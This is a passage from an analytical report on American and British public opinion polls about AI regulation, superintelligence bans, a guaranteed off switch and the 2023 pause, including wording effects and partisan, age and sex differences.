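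The guardrails in this question were rules on safety, security and transparency for AI systems, protection against extreme risks, and job protections such as retraining. None of them would lower electricity bills or make a data center quieter, although the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) describes communities as concerned about energy costs and local impact. Some respondents may have cared about the retraining, but others seem to have changed their answer about a data center because AI systems would be regulated.

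In February and March 2026, Annenberg asked a plainer question with a neutral option. It found that 49% opposed new data centers in their area, 21% supported them and 30% were neutral. Opposition had reached 61% by its summer survey, which began in the same month as the AI Policy Institute's poll. That is close to the 57% who would refuse an unregulated data center, so people who hear nothing about rules may assume there won't be any.

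Support for banning data centers fell by a third when respondents could choose guardrails instead, while support for banning more powerful AI fell by two-thirds. Respondents probably have firmer views about data centers near their homes than about AI that doesn't exist yet.

The number of options in a question can change which answer comes first, even when opinions are the same. Fox News (2025) asked registered voters whom they trusted most to regulate AI. The tech industry came first with 28%, followed by state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%), while another 11% wanted no regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, respondents preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. The three government options in the Fox poll drew a similar share, 61% combined.

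### Agreeing with statements about control

Between 82 and 86% of respondents agreed with each of the institute's three statements about control. The most popular was that there should be a guaranteed "off switch" for the most powerful AI systems. Another combined two claims, that there is a serious risk of losing control and that Congress should make sure someone addresses it, so people who doubted the risk but wanted Congress to keep watch had no good answer.

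The off-switch statement didn't specify who would hold the switch or how it would work. The institute's report lists several possibilities, including controls on specialized chips, withdrawing access to a model, and cutting power to a data center. It also notes that researchers have long treated reliable shutdown as an unsolved problem. If so, requiring a *guaranteed* off switch would in effect ban the most powerful systems until reliable shutdown was possible. Few respondents can have read the statement that way, since at least 65% agreed with it but didn't choose a ban over guardrails.

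The institute gave nobody the opposite statements, so its own data can't show how much acquiescence raised these figures. The reversed question in the 2023 AIMS survey allows a rough estimate. As *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports, support for regulation that slows AI was 71% and opposition 37%. Suppose acquiescence added *k* points to each figure, and *m*% of people had no view either way. Then

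(71 − *k*) + (37 − *k*) + *m* = 100

which gives *k* = (8 + *m*)/2. If everyone had a view, acquiescence added 4 points and real support was 67%. If a fifth had none, it added 14 points and real support was 57%. Support leads opposition by 34 points in both cases, because *k* cancels out.

*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reports average answers to the same two statements from 1,099 adults, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The averages were 4.90 for support and 3.40 for opposition. Consistent answers would add up to 8, but these add up to 8.30, so each average is about 0.15 too high, a small bias.

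Taking 4 to 14 points off the AI Policy Institute's 82% would leave 68 to 78%. Acquiescence may work differently in another poll, but it would have to be several times stronger to explain the gap between 82% and 21%. The difference in what the questions offered explains it much better.

### The 2023 pause questions

The best-documented test of wording in polling on AI concerns the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in March 2023. In YouGov's first poll on the proposal, 20,810 adults read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter asking for one because of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 69% supported the pause.

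That question included only the supporters' arguments, so YouGov ran an experiment later in April with 1,000 adult citizens. It randomly assigned each person to one of three versions: the original, a question with no arguments, or the original plus a reply from critics that the letter exaggerated the risks and threatened enormously beneficial research. The research organisation Rethink Priorities (2023) then ran its own version with 2,444 American adults.

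| Poll, April 2023 | What respondents read before the question | Support | Oppose |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov, first poll | More than 1,000 technology leaders want a pause | 69% | 13% |
| YouGov, experiment | No arguments | 57% | 22% |
| YouGov, experiment | More than 1,000 technology leaders want a pause | 61% | 19% |
| YouGov, experiment | The same, plus the critics' reply | 60% | 20% |
| Rethink Priorities | Some technology leaders want a pause and others disagree | 51% | 25% |

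YouGov's experiment was too small to establish its conclusion that wording had little effect. With about 333 people per version, the results for two versions would have to differ by more than 7 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

The largest gap in YouGov's results is between two groups who read the same words, 69% in the first poll and 61% in the experiment. The first poll came shortly after the open letter, and its respondents had just answered a question about how likely AI was to overtake human intelligence. In the experiment, the preceding questions were about human extinction. News coverage or question order therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the critics' reply.

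Rethink Priorities wanted to reduce demand effects, in which respondents give the answer they think the researcher wants. It changed YouGov's "more than 1,000" technology leaders to "some", because a large number suggests that informed people have already settled the matter. It also attributed the opposing view to "other technology leaders". YouGov had attributed it to unnamed critics, which gave them unequal standing with the leaders who wanted a pause.

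With these changes, 51% supported the pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% didn't know. The neutral answers don't explain the whole drop, because support was also lower among people who took a side, at 67% compared with 75% for YouGov's version with the critics' reply.

The rest could be due to the more even-handed wording, as Rethink Priorities suggests, or to the sample. Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, whose users see AI as less of a threat than other Americans do. To correct for differences between its sample and the public, it modelled how answers varied with age, sex, race, income, education, party and state, then predicted how the whole adult population would answer. This correction can't remove a difference in attitudes between Prolific users and people who match them on those traits.

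The AIMS survey got a similar result to YouGov's when it varied the arguments. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that support for a pause was 69.1% with the supporters' arguments and 65.9% with the critics'. Across all these wordings, supporters of a pause outnumbered opponents by at least two to one, and support ranged from 51% to 69%.

Answers to other questions from the same period varied more. In a Monmouth University poll in January 2023, only 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm. Three months later, a Rethink Priorities poll found 48%. Monmouth had described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", which may have brought hostile robots to mind, and it offered fewer answer options. But support for a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates drugs also differed, at 55% in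 Monmouth's poll and 70% in Rethink Priorities', even though the wording was nearly identical. Comparing the two polls can't isolate the effect of wording, since their samples and dates differ too.

### Caution and the race with China

A preference for caution means more if people keep it when the question mentions a drawback, and the drawback pollsters mention most often is losing ground to China. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters to choose the top priority for American AI policy. Of these voters, 19% chose "rapid advancement to maintain a global lead ahead of China and other nations" and 80% chose "careful development to address potential risks and effects within the United States". A Democratic and a Republican polling firm ran the survey jointly and drew the names at random from a voter file rather than using an opt-in panel.

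Each option combines two things, so a voter who wanted both careful development and a lead over China had to decide which mattered more.

Many voters probably want both. Three weeks earlier, the *National Tracking Poll* (2025), conducted for the technology industry group TechNet, found that 69% of 1,978 registered voters were concerned about other countries moving faster on AI and "potentially threatening America's long-term global security". If the two samples are comparable, about half of voters shared that concern and still prioritized careful development. TechNet's question mentioned a threat to security, which would have made it hard to answer "not concerned". In a Pew Research Center survey (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it important for the United States to be the leader in AI.

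Most voters in the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 poll favored national advantage except when it meant less scrutiny of AI companies. When the alternative was giving developers freedom to innovate, 71% gave priority to keeping powerful AI away from America's enemies and maintaining a strategic advantage. But 69% preferred a focus on safety review to helping American companies develop AI quickly.

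The argument about China seems to persuade some people. Shared international safety standards had the lowest support, at 55%, of the eight proposals presented with objections, and only their objection included the claim that China would continue "developing AI without restrictions". But the same objection also covered international agreements, which some people may simply dislike.

None of these questions requires people to accept that China will build superintelligence first, so the polls so far show only that most voters prefer caution to a race when they can still hope not to lose it.

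### Does the word "superintelligence" matter?

The polls on banning advanced AI use several terms, including "superintelligence", "superhuman AI" and "AI systems more powerful than those currently in existence". No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned people to different terms while keeping the rest of the question the same. The informal survey in which "superintelligent" AI drew slightly more opposition than self-improving AI doesn't isolate the effect of wording, because those phrases describe different things.

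The closest experiment comes from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026). Four groups of American participants read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems. Two of the groups read versions that described the systems in human terms, such as "think" and "make decisions", while the other two read about mechanisms and patterns. A fifth group read unedited articles about catastrophic risks from AI, one of which compared AI's power to that of nuclear weapons.

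All participants answered questions about topics such as losing control of AI and AI's overall effect on society, both before and after reading the articles. Among the 815 who passed a reading test, human-like wording made little or no difference. The articles about catastrophe changed people's views substantially.

This suggests that the information respondents are given about superintelligence affects their answers more than the term used for it. A pollster who adds that such AI could outmanoeuvre human organisations is giving respondents an argument, whatever the term. But the experiment used different words for the same systems, whereas "superintelligence" and "more powerful AI" refer to different systems, so the choice between those two terms could still have a large effect.

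Testing this would require a bigger sample than most polls have. Researchers would need about 1,500 people per version of the question to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two terms. YouGov's three groups of 333 could reliably detect only differences of about 11 points or more.

### What people know and imagine

The Future of Life Institute described Americans' knowledge of AI in autumn 2025 as "broad, but not deep". Most adults in its survey said they had a basic understanding or a working knowledge, and few claimed to be experts. In the December 2025 Fox News poll, 27% of voters said they never used AI tools such as ChatGPT, down from 38% in June, and another 25% said they rarely did.

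People with different experience may be thinking of different technologies. On 30 October 2025 the survey firm Second Raven asked 500 adults whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks; 50% agreed and 20% disagreed. An automated interviewer then asked what they had pictured. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven's report, says that most had thought of tools such as ChatGPT, but others had thought of search engines, fitness trackers or something futuristic.

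Only 36% had considered any effects on society, such as job losses. In that group 31% agreed and 39% disagreed, compared with 62% and 10% among those who had thought only about individuals. Second Raven, which conducts such interviews and has an interest in showing their value, attributes the difference to what people had in mind. Dislike of AI could also be the cause, since people who dislike it may be quicker to think of its harm to society. Either way, respondents asked about banning "more powerful" AI are answering different questions if one pictures a better search engine and another pictures a machine that could overthrow governments.

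Estimates of how many people believe in superintelligence vary just as much. Rethink Priorities found in 2023 that 67% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would become "more intelligent than people", a loose phrase that might include a chatbot with a good memory. The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* found that 49% expected superhuman AI within five years. In the informal survey, only 25 to 35% thought it would ever be possible.

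YouGov's April 2023 poll suggests that people form some of these opinions as they answer. Early in the poll, 43% said they were concerned about the possible end of the human race. Later, 46% were concerned about AI ending it, and 66% about nuclear weapons doing so. These answers are inconsistent, because anyone concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity should also be concerned about humanity ending. Naming a cause seems to make the danger more vivid, which increases the number who say they are concerned. A quarter of respondents were concerned that an alien invasion would wipe out humanity, a useful comparison for any poll on AI and extinction.

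Answers also depend on the time limit in the question. When YouGov set no deadline, 44% of respondents thought AI was at least somewhat likely to cause human extinction. Rethink Priorities found that 22% thought it at least moderately likely within 50 years, and 9% within ten years.

More familiarity with AI wouldn't necessarily reduce support for restrictions. In YouGov's experiment, people who often used AI tools were at least as likely as others to support a pause. They were also more likely to oppose one and much less likely to be unsure.

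### How much AI matters to voters

Salience depends heavily on whether the pollster brings AI up, as the next table shows.

| Date | Source | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Anthis and colleagues | AI safety is among the most important issues | 72.4% |
| December 2025 | Fox News | Extremely or very concerned about AI | 63% |
| April 2023 | Rethink Priorities | Worry at least a fair amount in daily life about AI's negative effects | 28% |
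| May–June 2026 | Jain | AI is one of their two top issues | 6% |
| July 2026 | Gallup | Technology is the country's most important problem | Under 0.5% |

The first figure comes from an agree/disagree item, which lets people call one issue important without ranking it above others. In the Fox News poll, AI came eighth of ten concerns, behind prices, health care costs and the decline of moral values, but ahead of climate change and illegal immigration. Concern about AI had risen 7 points since May 2023.

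Gallup's question is the hardest test because it gives people no list to choose from. Interviewers telephone a random sample of adults and ask what they think is the most important problem facing the country. In Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026), 28% of 1,200 people named the government or poor leadership in July 2026, and 12% named immigration. So few named the advancement of computers or technology that the share rounded to zero. That share had reached only 1% by the autumn, according to the monthly figures in Gallup's *Most Important Problem* (2026).

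Gallup's category may miss some concern about AI. Someone who fears losing their job to a chatbot might say "unemployment", though only 1% gave that answer in July. The question is also about problems facing the country today, so a person who expects superintelligence in ten years has no reason to mention it. Low salience means that few people are demanding action on the danger now, but it doesn't prove that people consider the danger unreal.

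Jain reports that 27% of voters in a poll by The Argument thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, and that 25% thought so without ranking AI among their top two issues. The remaining 2% or so are around 7% of those who expected extinction, so this group ranked AI among their top two issues hardly more often than voters overall, at 6%. An expectation of extinction that barely affects people's priorities can't be very firmly held, unless they think politicians could do nothing about it.

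Little evidence so far suggests that AI decides many votes. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers to most of the AI Policy Institute's questions, so even a voter who cares about AI may not see which party to choose. But 74% of the institute's respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue. Jain compares the situation to abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, when polls showed that the change would be unpopular but not how much it would hurt Republicans. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the poll with Jain, feared that only a crisis would make AI matter to voters.

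### Rough preferences and detailed policies

Rethink Priorities warned that its questions might be eliciting "pseudo-opinions", and the evidence on knowledge and salience partly supports that warning. But the answers may still reflect real preferences. A patient who knows nothing about clinical trials can sincerely want a drug tested before it is sold. The patient's answers about how many trials to require would be unreliable, but the patient would still object if the manufacturer ran none.

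Opinion on AI fits that description fairly well. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, voters ranked the three policies consistently. They preferred guardrails to the ban, the ban to no regulation, and guardrails to no regulation by the widest margin. Random answers would have produced three even splits. The institute also asked about federal oversight in eight ways, and support was always at least two and a half times opposition. The pause had more supporters than opponents in every version of the question, including the one Rethink Priorities designed to make agreement less tempting.

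These results may only show that people like the sound of safety. Respondents can approve of caution in a survey without giving anything up, and a bias towards cautious-sounding answers would push all of these polls in the same direction. The Fox News result is some evidence against this explanation, because four in five voters still preferred careful development when the alternative was a lead over China. No pollster in these surveys tested other trade-offs, such as giving up a cheaper service or waiting longer for a cure.

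The best-supported finding is a general preference for binding rules on companies before they build much more powerful AI. Opinions on the details are much weaker. People who have seldom thought about superintelligence are unlikely to have settled views on which systems a ban should cover or what would count as proof of safety. The 42% who supported a ban only until they saw another form of regulation had no settled preference for a ban.

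## Differences by party, age and sex in the United States

Democrats and Republicans give almost the same answers when pollsters ask whether humans should be able to control AI and switch it off. They differ more on banning more powerful systems and on whether AI is moving too fast. Age and sex sometimes divide people more than party does, although polls conflict on whether the old or the young are more worried.

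### Party gaps on control and bans

In its June 2026 report, the AI Policy Institute describes partisan differences as "negligible". On the off switch, for example, 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed. To judge such a gap, a reader needs the margin of error for a difference between two groups, which is wider than the margin for either group because both figures could be off:

1.96 × √( d × [ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂ ] )

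Here d is the design effect, p₁ and p₂ are the shares giving the answer in each group, and n₁ and n₂ are the group sizes. According to the AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), the poll included 362 Democrats and 339 Republicans, and its design effect was about 1.85. If both groups are at about 85%, p(1 − p) is 0.1275, and the margin is

1.96 × √( 1.85 × [ 0.1275/362 + 0.1275/339 ] ) ≈ 0.072

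or 7.2 points. The five-point gap on the off switch is within that margin, and would be even in a simple random sample, where the margin would be 5.3. But this doesn't prove that the parties agree. The true gap could plausibly be anything from Republicans being 2 points ahead to Democrats being 12 points ahead.

The next table applies the formula to other questions in the poll, using each party's own percentages.

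| Position chosen or supported | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Margin for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed off switch | 88% | 83% | 5 | 7.1 |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control | 84% | 83% | 1 | 7.5 |
| Safety standards, not "no regulation" | 82% | 77% | 5 | 8.1 |
| Temporary ban, not safety standards | 26% | 18% | 8 | 8.3 |
| Export controls on AI | 61% | 72% | 11 | 9.4 |
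| No new local data centers, if the alternative is unregulated ones | 63% | 49% | 14 | 9.9 |
| No new local data centers, if the alternative has guardrails | 44% | 29% | 15 | 9.6 |
| Temporary ban, not "no regulation" | 73% | 56% | 17 | 9.5 |

The AI Policy Institute's report describes the partisan gap on export controls as the widest in the study, but the full results contain at least five wider ones, including the last three in the table. With about 25 questions on AI, one or two gaps would probably exceed their margins of error by chance, but the 17-point gap is probably too large to be due to chance.

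The parties differ by 1 point on whether companies should wait until they can show control, and by 17 points on whether to ban more powerful AI when the alternative is no regulation. Republicans can agree with the first statement without giving anything up, whereas in the second question they must choose between a ban and leaving business unregulated. Even so, they preferred the ban by 56% to 24%. When the choice was between standards and no regulation, 77% of Republicans chose standards, so they seem more reluctant to support a ban than to support rules.

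The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (February 2026) shows a similar gap by presidential vote instead of party. In its broadest pair of statements, 89% of Kamala Harris's voters and 73% of Donald Trump's chose the one in which AI serves people and doesn't replace them. If each group had about 450 members, the margin for the difference would be about 8 points, so the 16-point gap is probably real. But it is weak evidence of different views on succession, because the other statement favoured fast progress without heavy rules and letting markets decide, which would appeal to many Trump voters whatever they think about humanity's future. Even so, only 14% of Trump voters chose it.

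Bryson Gillette reported that opponents of superhuman AI in the institute's autumn 2025 survey were politically similar to adults in general. Of the 16% who were "bought in" and wanted development to go ahead, 47% were Republicans. If Republicans made up 35 to 40% of the sample, about one in five of them held this view, compared with 13 or 14% of everyone else. Slow, heavily regulated development was the most popular approach to advanced AI in both parties.

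### How the parties changed places

According to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), Republicans were more likely than Democrats from 2021 to feel more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, but by June 2025 the parties were nearly level, at 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats. In earlier AI Policy Institute polling, cited in Tech Newsday's *US voters strongly prefer a cautious approach to AI*, 80% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats wanted policy to prevent AI from quickly becoming superhuman.

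Rutgers found that the parties have since swapped positions. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figures were 44% and 56%. Each survey included about 5,000 people, so swings of 11 and 12 points are unlikely to be due to chance. Overall confidence hardly changed and was 46% in 2026.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's two 2026 surveys fit the later Rutgers figures. In spring, 21% of Republicans and 13% of Democrats expected AI to have a positive impact on the country, and in summer 22% and 15% did. Democrats were more likely to expect a negative impact, by 45% to 38% in spring and 41% to 36% in summer. The surveys can't confirm that the parties switched places, because both took place after Rutgers' first wave and neither measured confidence in AI, but they suggest that the gap was fairly stable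 from spring to summer.

One plausible cause of the reversal is the change of president. A Democrat was in the White House in late 2024 and a Republican in August 2026, and people may trust AI more when their own side oversees it. Fox News reported that 36% of registered voters in January 2026 had confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, compared with 57% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* also describes a wide party difference in trust in the United States to regulate AI. If this explanation is right, the parties could switch back under a Democratic president even if people had learned nothing new about AI.

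It would also explain why the party gap on regulation varies so much between polls. Rutgers found that 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation, a gap of 5 points. In Annenberg's summer survey, 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, a gap of 22 points. Annenberg's respondents were judging the government's record, which gives Democrats an extra reason to answer "too little" while Trump is president.

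In another poll, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, published in the Cobb County Courier, reports that party had no significant effect after adjusting for income, age, ideology and other characteristics. However, ideology and party overlap so heavily that adjusting for one can hide most of the other's effect. The unadjusted gap would still matter to a senator whose voters are mostly conservative Republicans.

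### Older and younger people

The AI Policy Institute found its widest demographic split by age. Among voters under 35, 41% were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73% of those aged 65 and older. The margin of error for this difference is about 11 points, so the 32-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, Annenberg found a large age gap in the opposite direction.

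| Poll (2026) | Recruitment | Answer | Youngest group | Aged 65 and older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, June | Opt-in, likely voters | More concerned than excited | 41% (under 35) | 73% |
| AI Policy Institute, June | Opt-in, likely voters | Want a guaranteed off switch | 74% (under 35) | 94% |
| YouGov, May | Opt-in, adults | AI is moving too fast | 64% (under 30) | 79% |
| Annenberg, spring | Random, adults | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 53% (under 30) | 32% |
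| Annenberg, summer | Random, adults | AI's impact on the US will be negative | 47% (under 30) | 30% |

The polls asked different questions, and a retired person could worry about the risks of AI while expecting it to benefit the country overall. But the recruitment method may also matter. Fortune reported that the September poll by the Associated Press and NORC, which also used a random sample of adults, found more concern among people under 30 than among those aged 60 and older. Both opt-in polls in the table found the reverse. Fox News, which samples from voter files, got mixed results. In its December 2025 poll, voters under 30 were more likely than those over 65 to favour careful development, but a month later older voters were more likely to think AI was moving too fast.

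Careless answers could account for some of the AI Policy Institute's age gap. Among its youngest respondents, 13% disagreed that there should be an off switch, compared with 2% of the oldest. The youngest were also much less likely to support protection for whistleblowers at AI companies (51% against 78%), and their support was lower for nearly every proposal, as it would be if some of them were clicking at random. But careless answers can't explain all of their responses, because 64% of them preferred the ban to no regulation, compared with 53% of voters aged 35 to 49.

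Young people's pessimism in the Annenberg surveys may concern harms other than extinction or loss of control. In summer, 67% of adults under 30 expected AI to harm the environment, compared with 35% of those 65 and older. Fear for their own jobs seems to be a smaller factor. In spring, 29% of adults under 30 worried that they could lose their job or some of their hours because of AI, compared with 44% of people aged 30 to 49. The age groups hardly differed on regulation. In summer, 74% of the youngest and 70% of the oldest said the government had done too little.

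### Men and women

Women are more worried about AI than men are. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned than excited, a gap about twice the poll's margin of error. Given a choice between no regulation and a temporary ban on AI, 26% of men and 10% of women chose no regulation. Men and women did not really differ on the off switch (87% of men, 85% of women).

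Bryson Gillette's profiles suggest that the difference between men and women extends to superhuman AI. Men made up 66% of its supporters. Since about 49% of adults are men, roughly 22% of men and 11% of women must have supported it. Supporters were also younger than average and more likely to work in technology.

Women's greater concern doesn't always appear as greater support for a policy, because more women say they are unsure. The AI Policy Institute found that 69% of men and 61% of women supported a formal safety review of advanced models, while 20% of women were unsure, twice the share of men. Among those who took a side, about 77% of each sex supported it.

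Sex also accounts for part of the difference between the parties. Women were 64% of the Democrats in this poll and 47% of the Republicans. Multiplying that 17-point difference by the 18-point gap in concern between women and men gives about 3 points, a third of the 9-point gap in concern between Democrats (61%) and Republicans (52%). By the same calculation, sex accounts for less than 2 points of the 17-point party gap on the ban versus no regulation, so that gap has more to do with politics.

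### Religion and use of AI

Religion could strongly affect attitudes about succession, because a person who believes that only humans have souls has a reason to reject machine successors, however capable or kind. But pollsters seldom report results by religion, and neither the AI Policy Institute nor Annenberg does.

The closest evidence is a study of 16 concerns about AI by Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes online tools for better reasoning. Only spirituality and being a woman predicted how concerned people were more than negligibly, and both effects were very modest. The statistical model explained 8% of the variation in concern. Political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern, but the data date from October 2025, according to the technical report by Travis M., and the views of the parties' supporters may have diverged since. Spirituality is an imprecise measure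 of religion, since it can include people who belong to no church and exclude some who do.

Frequent AI users were less pessimistic about AI in general than people who never used it, but more worried that it would end humanity. Annenberg's heavy users were much less likely than non-users to expect AI to harm the country. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Using AI may make its power more believable. People who try new tools may also be more likely to worry about catastrophes, since those who never used AI were less concerned about some other causes of extinction too.

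Heavy AI users support regulation slightly less than non-users do. In Annenberg's summer survey, 63% of heavy users thought the government had done too little, compared with 71% of non-users. Bryson Gillette found a stronger pattern in views on superhuman AI. Among people who favored it, 42% used AI tools every day, while 27% of opponents had never used them.

### An issue without a party

Democrats and Republicans may have similar views on human control because voters in both parties value having humans in charge, and would continue to even if politicians fought over it. Or they may agree only because neither party has taken up the issue, so voters have no party position to follow.

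Much of the evidence fits the second interpretation. In the informal survey from 2025 and 2026, two-thirds of Americans didn't associate AI extinction risk with either party, and the rest were evenly split over which party they associated it with. Neither party has a clear reputation for handling AI well, either. In April 2026, 51% of registered voters thought the Democrats would handle it better and 46% the Republicans, a difference within the margin of error, according to Fox News (2026). In an NBC News poll about seven weeks earlier, 33% thought both parties were inadequate on AI and another 24% saw little difference between them (The Washington Times, 2026). *Poll* (Smith, 2026), NBC's own account, also reports that voters trust neither party with AI.

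If the second interpretation is right, opinions should diverge once politicians take sides, and there are signs that this has begun. In March 2026, YouGov found that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that a technology would end the human race. YouGov's series on AI ending humanity showed almost no gap between liberals and conservatives in 2023, but a 17-point gap by September 2026. In early May, YouGov (2026) found that 77% of Democrats and 68% of Republicans thought AI was moving too fast. Three weeks later, the figures were 71% and 66% on a similar question from YouGov (2026). In the Associated Press and NORC poll in September, they were about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans.

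The jump from 5 points to about 25 may be exaggerated because it compares different pollsters. Its direction is still what one would expect, since Trump has argued against slowing AI development because he fears that China would gain an advantage, and Republican voters may be following him. In the September poll, two-thirds of adults disapproved of his handling of AI, which gives Democratic politicians a reason to make it a party issue.

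Agreement on human control has lasted longer. In the same poll, most Democrats and most Republicans still wanted the government to make it a priority. This may reflect a deeper shared value, but the agreement hasn't been tested much. Trump objects to slowing down, and a Republican can agree with him and still want an off switch. The agreement would be tested if a party leader opposed a specific control measure by arguing that it would let China win.

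## Differences between countries

If Americans' views on AI follow their party leaders, people in other countries might answer differently. Few polls can test this, because most surveys outside the United States don't cover superintelligence, bans or AI replacing humanity. British polls have covered superintelligence and bans, with results much like the American ones. The big international surveys include as many as 47 countries, but their questions are mainly about AI products, jobs and trust in governments.

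### British polls on smarter-than-human AI

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on powerful AI, has commissioned two British polls from YouGov and published a summary of each. *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) covers the first, from 18 and 19 October 2023. *2025 Poll Results* (2025) covers the second, which surveyed 2,344 UK adults online on 16 and 17 January 2025. Both summaries paraphrase most of the questions.

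| Date | Proposal | Support |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | An international treaty to ban "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% |
| October 2023 | Preventing AI from rapidly acquiring superhuman abilities | 74% |
| October 2023 | Slowing the increase in AI capabilities | 57% (24% opposed) |
| January 2025 | Prohibiting smarter-than-human AI | 60% |
| January 2025 | Prohibiting AI that can improve itself recursively | 63% |
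| January 2025 | Prohibiting AI that can break out of its environment | 75% |

The 2023 answers are hard to reconcile, because slightly more people supported a treaty banning smarter-than-human AI than supported merely slowing AI down. A few people may want fast progress that stops at the human level, but many were probably reacting to the general direction of each proposal, as Americans did in the 2023 AIMS survey. The treaty was more popular among people who had voted to leave the European Union (69%) than among those who had voted to remain (60%). One might expect Leave voters to be warier of international agreements, so the word "ban" may have mattered more to them than "treaty".

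In 2025, respondents distinguished more clearly between dangers, and were 15 points more likely to support prohibiting AI that can escape than AI that is merely smarter than people. Perrigo (2025), in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, reports that 87% would back a law making developers prove their systems safe before release, so at least 27% supported proof of safety but not a ban on smarter-than-human AI. ControlAI also asked people to compare the current unregulated approach with government supervision, and they preferred supervision. Neither summary reports a choice between a ban and the kind of safety rules that most of the AI Policy Institute's American respondents preferred.

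The two summaries also don't report any question about succession. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's executive director, told Perrigo that the public wants "systems that help them, not systems that replace them". That may be true, but someone could support every proposal in the table because they fear cyberattacks.

Other British surveys used less drastic questions. Public First found that 21% of UK adults thought trying to create a superintelligence was a good idea, and that 40% hadn't known leading AI companies were trying to create one. Enthusiasm was lower in the informal American survey, but its question was worded differently.

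Results from other countries match American ones most closely on the pace of AI development. *UK Compass*, a report by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, used a YouGov survey of 2,911 UK adults from December 2025. It found that 65% thought AI was developing too fast and 2% too slowly, almost exactly what Pew found in the United States two months later. Asked to choose, 85% wanted stronger laws and 10% preferred voluntary industry guidelines. But 80% distrusted the government's ability to control AI, so at least 65% wanted stronger laws despite that distrust.

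NatCen, a social research organisation, reports that in 2024/25, 65% of Britons said they would be more comfortable with AI if they could appeal its decisions to a human. Like American support for a legal right to a real person, this concerns particular decisions.

### Surveys of several countries at once

The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public input into AI, comes closest to asking people worldwide whether they would accept AI authority. It questioned more than 6,000 people in 70 countries over seven rounds of its Global Dialogues in 2025. The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that 58% trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives.

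That figure may not show support for successionism, since it may reflect low opinions of politicians more than high opinions of AI. People can also trust a chatbot's advice without wanting to obey it. The Collective Intelligence Project's *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)* reports that people in the dialogue on AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, valued convenience "but not at the expense of control". The participants answered through an AI-enabled interface, which may have put off people who dislike AI. The dialogues also can't be used to compare countries reliably. The eighth round, described in the Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries, or about 16 per country. Even with perfect random sampling, a national result based on 16 people has a margin of error of about 24 percentage points.

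The Seismic Foundation, a nonprofit that tries to mobilise the public on AI, surveyed more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe for *On the Razor's Edge*, a report published in July 2025. The report's press release emphasises personal harms such as damage to relationships. The foundation has a strategic reason to study such harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper partly by Seismic staff, argues that warnings about extinction haven't produced lasting public mobilisation. It attributes this partly to people's reluctance to think about death and their difficulty in grasping exponential growth.

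People in many countries worry about AI when a poll lists it as a possible concern. In June 2026, GZERO Media (2026) described a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Indonesia, Japan, Nigeria and Brazil. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, which put it ahead of immigration and energy security. Respondents could have taken "AI development" to mean anything from job losses to extinction.

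### Benefits, nervousness and trust in government

Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI gathers the main international surveys in its yearly *AI Index Report* (2026). In one of them, the polling company Ipsos interviewed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. Of these, 59% agreed that AI products and services have more benefits than drawbacks, and 52% said such products made them nervous.

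In Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, more people were excited about AI products than nervous about them. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous. Between 2022 and 2025, the share who thought the benefits of AI outweighed the drawbacks rose by 12 points in Germany and 10 in France, but in India, nervousness rose by 14 points in a single year.

The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries and found a similar divide between richer and poorer countries. According to Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI*, 38% of people in advanced economies said the benefits of AI outweigh the risks, and 37% said the reverse. In emerging economies, half said the benefits were greater.

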